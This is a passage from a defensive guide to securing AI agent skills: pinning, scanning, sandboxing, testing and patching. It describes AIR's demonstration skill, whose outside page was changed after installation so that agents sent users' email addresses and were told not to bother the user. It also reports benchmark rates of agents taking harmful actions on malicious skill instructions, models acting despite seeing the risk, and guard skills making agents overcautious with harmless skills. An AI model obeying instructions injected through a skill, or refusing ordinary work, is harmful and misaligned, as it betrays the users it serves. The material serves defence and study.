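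After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. Agents that followed the new version sent AIR their users' email addresses, the only data AIR had designed the test to collect. A real attacker could have targeted anything the agent could reach.

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of all of them. These claims have not been independently confirmed, and AIR was launching a skill marketplace at the time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the 26,000 figure to AIR. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

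There is better evidence of how the malicious skill worked than of how widely it spread. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and found that the file was still available there in September.

The reviewers judged one version of the skill's files and, at best, one version of the page. Let *F(t)* be the files in the skill's folder on day *t* and *W(t)* the outside content that the agent uses that day. A review on day 0 still applies on day *t* only if

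F(t) = F(0) and W(t) = W(0)

Someone who decides once, in January, to install a skill and then uses it every working day runs it about 250 times that year. Either part of the skill can change before any of those runs.

TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs, part of the security firm Zenity, found attackers had already cloned skills and later added code to the files to steal credentials. Keeping an exact copy of a clean version would have protected a user from the added code, but not from AIR's skill, because its files stayed the same and only the page changed. Packages that a skill installs without a pinned version create the same problem.

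R can never fully meet the condition, even if its author is honest, because its service returns a new answer every time. The user can pin R's files and packages but has to treat each answer as new, unreviewed text.

### What a scan can find

Kassis and colleagues scan their library with a third-party tool and publish the results. The report of 24 August 2026 covers all 163 skills and rates 147 of them as safe. It also lists 988 findings, 34 of them critical, and a reader who saw only these totals might conclude that the library was dangerous.

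But 28 of the critical findings came from three rules that flag a skill that both reads an environment variable and makes a network call. A skill that reads its own key and calls its own service does both, and the maintainers have identified this pattern as a systematic false positive. If R read its key directly instead of using a broker, the rules would presumably flag it whether or not its author was honest.

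Some of the 28 findings could still be correct. The maintainers had checked the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan and found none of them valid, but they hadn't yet checked the August results. They confirmed and fixed a problem that a different rule had flagged, so ignoring the scanner would also have been a mistake.

False alarms are hard to avoid when most skills are harmless. Let *m* be the share of skills that are malicious, *c* the share of those that a scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. Then

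share of flagged skills that are malicious = *c* × *m* / (*c* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. ESET's figures are 3,000 malicious skills in 900,000. If a scanner caught 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest (both rates are invented), it would flag 2,700 malicious skills and 17,940 harmless ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be right.

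Scanners also miss malicious skills. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. An attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes, because the scanner checks a fixed package. ClawHub added automatic scanning after early reports of malicious skills. In an analysis covering February to May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved after Unit 42 reported them.

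Still, a scan takes little effort and is worth running before installation. It can detect known malware and careless mistakes, such as a password in a script. Scanners that use a language model can also find harmful instructions in a skill with almost no code, as VirusTotal's did with the finance skill. ClawHub rescans active skills every day, according to The Hacker News, so it can catch some changes made after publication, but not necessarily a change to an outside page.

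A scanner is more useful if it marks uncertain cases as uncertain. According to JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the company's scanner labels a skill "malicious" only when it has strong proof, and "suspicious" when the behaviour could be harmless in a context the scanner can't see. If a skill like R is labelled "suspicious", the user can check which server the code contacts and what it sends there. A clean result is weaker evidence and isn't a reason to loosen the sandbox.

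Scanning a private skill may also mean sharing its contents with another company. VirusTotal describes an experimental OpenClaw plugin that by default sends only a hash of each instruction file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. This keeps the text private, but a hash can identify only files VirusTotal already has on record.

### When harmless skills work together

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) and *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found that skills that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Sandboxing each skill separately doesn't prevent this, because the model can carry information from one skill to another.

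Suppose P converts a confidential contract, and the user then asks R for an invoice based on it. P can read the contract but can't use the network, while R can contact its service but can't open the contract. If the model copies all of P's output into R's request, the contract leaves the computer. This can happen even if both sandboxes work correctly and both authors are honest.

As in a shared sandbox, what matters is the combined access, which here includes the model's own tools:

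G(session) = G(P) ∪ G(Q) ∪ G(R) ∪ G(the model's own tools)

*When Safe Skills Collide* also argues for securing the whole set of installed skills. Checking each new skill on its own isn't enough, because a skill that only reads files may become risky when the user adds another that only uses the network.

Separate sandboxes still help here because they stop Q's script from taking the contract directly and leave fewer paths to check. But someone also has to control what the model passes between the sandboxes. The simplest way is not to make all the skills available at once. A user with a confidential contract can convert it in a session without R or any other skill that contacts a service, as long as the host's own web tools are off too. However, the user must then start another session for the invoice and enter the details again.

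Scanners have trouble with combinations of skills as well. In the scan by Kassis and colleagues, 449 of the 988 findings concerned two or more skills, and one finding listed nearly every skill that reads data as a possible link in a chain. That may be true, but it doesn't help the user decide which skills to keep apart.

### Measures beyond the sandbox

Four measures address much of the harm that the sandbox doesn't prevent. None is difficult to understand, but each takes time or makes the agent less convenient to use.

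| Measure | What it prevents for R | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed content | R's files change after the user has reviewed them | Someone has to review and install updates |
| Approval of consequential actions | R sends a wrong invoice unnoticed | Interruptions, and approvals given out of habit |
| Protected memory and configuration | R's instructions remain after the user deletes it | The agent can't save useful changes by itself |
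| Control of data between skills | R receives a whole contract for one invoice | Someone has to define what each skill may receive |

To keep a skill's content from changing, the user can save a copy of the exact revision, with its packages, and read the differences before accepting a new one. If the instructions depend on an outside page, the user can save a reviewed copy in the skill's folder, change the link to point to it and block the original address. The saved copy will eventually be out of date. AIR's skill told the agent to rely on the latest documentation, which Hoppe points out would be normal advice for a new development kit. If a skill uses such a kit, someone may have to review the documentation every few weeks.

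Approval works best for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or publishing a file. The host or broker should ask for it and, for a payment, show the actual recipient, amount and bank account, because R's instructions can influence a summary written by the model. Asking the model to check with the user isn't enough, since AIR's skill included an instruction to handle the setup without bothering the user.

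If the user sends forty invoices a day and spends 15 seconds approving each one, the checks take ten minutes. The bigger problem is that someone who has approved forty correct invoices may not read the next one. The broker could ask only when the recipient or bank account is new, or when the amount is unusually large. The user would then have fewer requests to read, but a dishonest R could still send a known client an invoice for a slightly wrong amount.

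For memory and configuration, VirusTotal recommends making persistent instruction files unchangeable by default, watching them for changes and reviewing them like code. The agent then can't save new information to these files, such as a client's preference for invoices in French, unless the user unlocks them. As a compromise, the agent could write suggestions to a separate file that it doesn't load automatically, and the user could copy the good ones into the protected files once a week. The user should also keep a clean copy of the protected files to compare them against after deleting a skill.

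Controlling the data between skills means passing only what the next one needs. For an invoice based on the contract, the host could accept just these fields:

```
client_id: 1042
amount: 4000.00
currency: USD
due_date: 2027-01-15
```

A small program outside the model can check that the client exists and that the amount is a number, and reject any other field. R then can't receive the contract's confidential terms through this hand-over, even if R's instructions call for them. The check has to cover every way the model can reach R, or the model may run R's script with the full text.

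Free text weakens this protection. If the user adds a 500-character notes field, it can hold a password or the most sensitive sentence in the contract. Some jobs, such as translation by an outside service, need the whole document. No sandbox setting can keep the text from a service that needs it, so the user has to decide whether that service may see the contract at all.

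## Testing the isolation and keeping it through updates

Users can test whether the environments and sandboxes work as intended, though no test can show whether R's service should be trusted with a contract. The tests are worth running because isolation can fail without an error message. For example, a typo in a launcher may run P in Q's environment. An update can also break a working set-up, so the tests should be easy to repeat.

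### A test for P, Q and R

The user needs harmless inputs that stay the same: a short report for P, a small data file for Q and an invoice to an invented client for R. R's broker should use a dummy key and connect to a test account or a stand-in server. The procedure is then:

1. Build each environment from its lockfile in an empty directory and save the list of installed packages.
2. Run each skill alone and keep the output.
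3. Start again with empty directories, then set up and run the skills in the order P, Q, R.
4. Do the same in the order R, Q, P.
5. Compare the outputs and package lists with those from the first two steps.
6. Look for files and processes that the skills left behind.
7. In each sandbox, try to read a dummy secret and contact a forbidden address.

Two orders, one the reverse of the other, are enough for a large collection too, because each skill then runs once before and once after every other. For fifty skills, this takes 100 runs, while testing all 1,225 pairs in both orders would take 4,900. Using only two orders can miss a fault if a third skill undoes it, so a pair with a known conflict, such as P and Q, should also have its own test.

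The outputs don't have to match byte for byte. A PDF usually contains its creation time, so it makes more sense to compare the text and appearance of the pages. For R, the user can compare the client, amount and bank account in the service's records.

These commands help with the sixth step:

```
touch ~/test-start
# run the skills here
find ~ /tmp/ -newer ~/test-start -type f
ps -u "$USER" -o pid,lstart,command
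```

The `find` command lists files that have changed since the test began, and `ps` lists the user's running programs with their start times. Other open programs will add entries to both lists. A hostile skill can also fake a file's date, so this method is better for finding accidents than attacks.

For the last step, the user can run a small probe in place of each skill's script:

```
import os, sys, urllib.request

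secret, address = sys.argv[1:]
print("variable:", "DUMMY_SECRET" in os.environ)
try:
    open(secret).read()
    print("file: readable")
except OSError as error:
    print("file:", error)
try:
    urllib.request.urlopen(address, timeout=5)
    print("network: open")
except OSError as error:
    print("network:", error)
```

The probe should first run outside the sandbox with the variable set, and it should find the variable, read the file and reach the address. Without this check, a mistyped path or a broken server could look like a successful block. Inside each sandbox, all three attempts should fail. R's sandbox should still reach the broker, and the broker should reject an invoice with a stranger's bank account.

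| Check | Expected result | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill alone | A PDF with the letterhead, a chart, an invoice in the test account | A missing dependency or sandbox rules that are too strict |
| Package versions after both orders | `lib` 1.9 for P and 2.1 for Q | A shared environment or an install command that used the wrong one |
| Outputs after both orders | The same as when each skill ran alone | If the versions are right, a shared setting, variable or file |
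| New files | Only in the run folders | A script with a fixed output path |
| Processes | None left running | A server or slow job that the launcher doesn't stop |
| Dummy secret | Out of reach | An inherited variable or file rules that are too broad |
| Forbidden address | No connection | Network rules that are too broad or a command that ran outside the sandbox |

Claude Code fails the file check by default because its read rules are too broad. After tightening them, the user should also ask the agent to open the dummy file with its own file tool, because the sandbox doesn't cover that tool.

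So far, the user has run the scripts directly. The agent may skip the launcher or choose P2, so the user should also give it the same jobs as ordinary requests and check the record of tool calls. One success proves little, because the agent doesn't always make the same choice. If it goes wrong in 10% of runs, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three runs and doesn't fall below 5% until 29.

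### Tests that exist and tests that run

Kassis and colleagues have a test suite for each of the 105 skills with scripts in their library, but only the 20 suites for skills whose scripts need no scientific packages run automatically when someone proposes a relevant change. The other 85 each need their own environment, and the hosted machine can't build all of them. The contributor guide tells maintainers to run those 85 locally before a release, but the repository doesn't record whether they did.

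The automatic tests therefore leave out the skills most likely to have version conflicts. The library has about 9.7 releases a month, so following the guide for every release would mean roughly 825 local suite runs a month, and it would be easy to skip some.

A check can also cover less than its maintainers think. One set of ten structural checks is documented as covering every skill, but the code runs it only on the 105 skills with scripts. When Kassis and colleagues ran the checks on all 163 skills, they found broken file paths in two that the automatic run had left out.

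The test of P, Q and R together is still needed even if all 105 suites are run. The library's runner gives each skill a fresh environment and process, so it can't test what happens when one skill runs after another on a user's machine.

### What the model does with a risky skill

The probe shows what a script can reach, regardless of how the model behaves. Two benchmarks measure how often a skill leads an agent to do something harmful in response to an innocent request.

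*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 155 attacks on 47 tasks from SkillsBench. The user's request stays as close to the original as possible, and the harmful material is in the skill's instructions or in supporting files, such as helper scripts, container settings, stored memories and packages. The agent works through the task in a running environment, and a script written for that case then checks the files and logs for signs of the intended harm, such as leaked text in the finished document.

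For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 175,891 real skills from two public marketplaces, narrowed these to 1,799 candidates with a scanner and language models, and kept 263 after further sampling and human review. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious. The other 124 are dangerous only in some contexts, for instance when a skill does more than the user authorised.

Each skill has an ordinary task and a made-up home folder with fake credentials. The test environment keeps the project, the skill and the logs in separate directories. Local stand-ins for web services, databases and deployment commands return fixed answers and record every call. A language model then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent did anything unsafe.

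Five combinations of host and model appear in both studies:

| Host and model | Harmful action, SkillSafetyBench | Harmful action, OpenSkillRisk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 17.1% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.1 | 33.5% | 20.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 19.4% |
| Codex, GLM 5.1 | 50.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 43.7% |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in each study. The highest rate was 50.3% among the nine agent-model combinations in SkillSafetyBench and 52.9% among the fifteen in OpenSkillRisk, for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

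The host also affects the results, but not consistently. With GLM 5.1, Codex did much worse than Claude Code in SkillSafetyBench and slightly better in OpenSkillRisk. The system prompt in OpenSkillRisk told agents to put the user's goal above the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks. Without that prompt, the rates might have been higher.

Agents were more careful with suspicious code than with bad advice. In SkillSafetyBench, attacks through interpreters, loaders and similar components succeeded in 19.2% of cases on average, while misleading rules, examples and reference material succeeded in 58.7%. In OpenSkillRisk, the average rate of unsafe actions was 22.0% for plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for those risky only in context.

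Gemini 3.1 Pro warned the user in 72.6% of cases, but in 8.0% of all cases it recognised the risk and still took the unsafe action, or warned the user only afterwards.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a guard skill with safety advice. Leaving it in the skills folder for the agent to find lowered the rate of unsafe actions by at most 4.2 points. Loading it before every risky skill lowered the rate by 11 to 21 points, depending on the model, but agents were then overcautious with 22.5% of harmless skills. A user might accept that overcaution for a new skill from a stranger, but probably not for everyday work.

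Jin and colleagues tested two other defences on 60 of their cases. Written safety rules made attacks on Codex less successful, but Codex also completed fewer tasks. For Claude Code, they added guards that check tool calls. The guards blocked several risky calls, but the attacks' overall success rate did not fall.

Neither benchmark measures the strength of a user's sandbox. If an agent sends a fake key to a stand-in server, OpenSkillRisk counts this as unsafe, although a user's network rules might have stopped the same request. If the model refuses to send the key, the sandbox remains untested. For one kind of harm,

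share of runs with harm = *a* × *s*

where *a* is the share of runs in which the agent attempts it and *s* is the share of those attempts that the sandbox lets through. Take 17.1% for *a* and suppose the sandbox stops nine attempts in ten (an invented figure). The harm then occurs in 1.7% of runs. With a model that attempts it in 43.7% of runs, the share is 4.4%.

If P has no network access, it can't send its document away directly, so *s* is zero for that risk and the choice of model hardly matters. For a dishonest invoice from R, *s* may be close to 1, since R needs permission to create invoices. A careful model also gives little protection against hostile code in a script if it runs the script without reading it.

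### Recording what is installed

A test result applies only to the files the user tested. For P, a useful record might look like this:

```
source:       example-author/office-skills
path:         skills/convert-documents
commit:       4b7d0e2 (store the full hash)
packages:     convert-documents.lock
environment:  ~/skill-envs/convert-documents-4b7d0e2
tested:       5 December 2026; alone, P-Q-R, R-Q-P; passed
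```

A commit hash identifies one exact state of the repository. A version tag is easier to read, but the author can later point it at different files.

Some installers keep part of this record automatically. According to Mintlify, the lockfile of the Skills CLI, Vercel's command-line installer, lists each skill's source, path, folder hash, and installation and update dates. The hash can reveal a change, but it can't restore the old files. Vercel added the installed commit to the lockfile in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes*. With that commit, the user can fetch the same files again as long as the repository keeps them.

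Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has a stricter routine for its own repository. Flutter's *Third-Party Agent Skills* requires one folder for each source repository, containing the original licence and a lockfile, which the installer must generate and nobody may write by hand. Individual projects use symbolic links to the skills in these folders.

This makes it easy to see which skills came from outside and to remove everything from one source. The arrangement, which Flutter calls isolation, separates only the skills' files, not their packages or their access.

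Skills can also come inside JavaScript packages. *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the package manager vlt can link these skills to coding agents and pin their versions in its lockfile. vlt also filters out known malicious packages using data from Socket, the security company that published the report. These features don't help with P, because it is a separate folder with a Python script.

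A pinned or approved skill may still change in ways the user doesn't expect. In Astro's *docs/lockfile*, a skill labeled `pin` keeps its chosen version name, but an update can still refresh the commit behind that name, so the files may change if the name refers to a branch. pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, links a package's skills only after the user approves them. But according to its documentation, the approval covers every later version, so new instructions can reach the agent without further approval.

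### Replacing a skill

When P's author publishes a new version, the user can replace the old one in five steps:

1. Download the new revision into a separate folder and read the differences, including those in SKILL.md.
2. Build a new environment in an empty directory.
3. Repeat the tests with the same inputs as before.
4. Change the launcher to use the new script and the new environment.
5. Delete the old version after a week or so without problems.

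Until the tests pass, the new folder should stay outside the places where the agent looks for skills, or the agent will see two skills for the same job. The environment needs its final name from the start, because a Python virtual environment stores its path in some of its files and may break if the user moves it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that `vlt install` only downloads and unpacks JavaScript packages, while `vlt build` runs installation scripts from the packages the user trusts. The user can therefore read the downloaded files before any of their code runs.

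During the last step, the user should look for scheduled jobs and other scripts that call the old environment by its full path, because these would keep using its packages even though P's launcher no longer does. The user should also correct any note in the agent's memory that applies only to the old version.

### Ten copies of the same flaw

Pinning a dependency prevents unexpected version changes, but it also keeps known flaws in place. For example, ten skills might have separate environments that all contain version 3.1 of `parser`, an invented Python package for reading documents. If a researcher finds that a specially prepared document can make version 3.1 run an attacker's code, and the package's author fixes this in version 3.2, each environment will still get 3.1 until someone changes its lockfile.

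First, the user has to find every copy:

```
ls -d ~/skill-envs/*/lib/python*/site-packages/parser-*.dist-info
```

This command reads only folder names, so it doesn't run any code from the skills. It misses copies in containers, in other folders and inside the skills themselves. For JavaScript packages, vlt can search every project on the computer at once. For example, it can find all projects that use an old version of React, a library for building user interfaces (Clarke, 2026, *vlt 1.0 & Hosted Package Registries*).

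The ten skills may need different amounts of work:

| Skills | What keeps them on version 3.1 | What the user does | Day of the fix |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 6 | Only the lockfile | Makes a new lockfile, rebuilds and retests | 1 |
| 2 | An exact pin in the script | Changes the pin, rebuilds and retests | 3 |
| 1 | Another package that requires a version below 3.2 | Waits for a new release of that package | 10 |
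| 1 | Code that fails with version 3.2 | Waits for the skill's author to change it | 14 |

One way to measure the exposure is to add up the days each skill spends with the flaw:

6 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 10 + 1 × 14 = 36 skill-days

With one shared environment, the user would have only one copy to update, but the slowest skill would hold back the other nine. The user could also remove the last two skills on day 1 and do without them:

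| | Separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rebuilds, if the user keeps all ten skills | 10 | 1 |
| Exposure, if the user keeps all ten skills | 36 skill-days | 140 skill-days |
| Exposure, if the user removes two on day 1 | 14 skill-days | 26 skill-days |

The user has to retest every remaining skill in either case. Separate environments take more rebuilding, but they let the user fix most skills sooner. That advantage disappears if the user overlooks a copy, since one forgotten environment adds 365 skill-days in a year. Waiting for skill authors to change their pins is also risky, because many pins on ClawHub point to flawed versions.

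A skill that opens documents from strangers needs the fix before one that reads only the user's own files. If the user can't fix everything on the first day, P can wait, because its sandbox would limit an attacker who took control through `parser` to one document and no network connection. An attacker could do more damage through a skill with an account and a connection.

Some users delay every update so that others have time to discover a malicious one. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a system at Workloft that checks 60 skills, plugins and local packages for changes every day. Workloft normally waits 14 days before trusting a changed skill. In Alfred and Bob's own test, the system handled all ten planted cases correctly.

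The same delay would leave all ten skills with the flaw for two weeks, a total of 140 skill-days. Workloft allows exceptions with a written reason, and fixing a serious known flaw is a good reason. The user should still read the changes and run the tests first, because attackers can disguise a malicious release as a security fix.

If the tenth skill's author never makes it work with version 3.2, the user will eventually have to replace the skill. Until then, it should run without network access and open only documents the user created.
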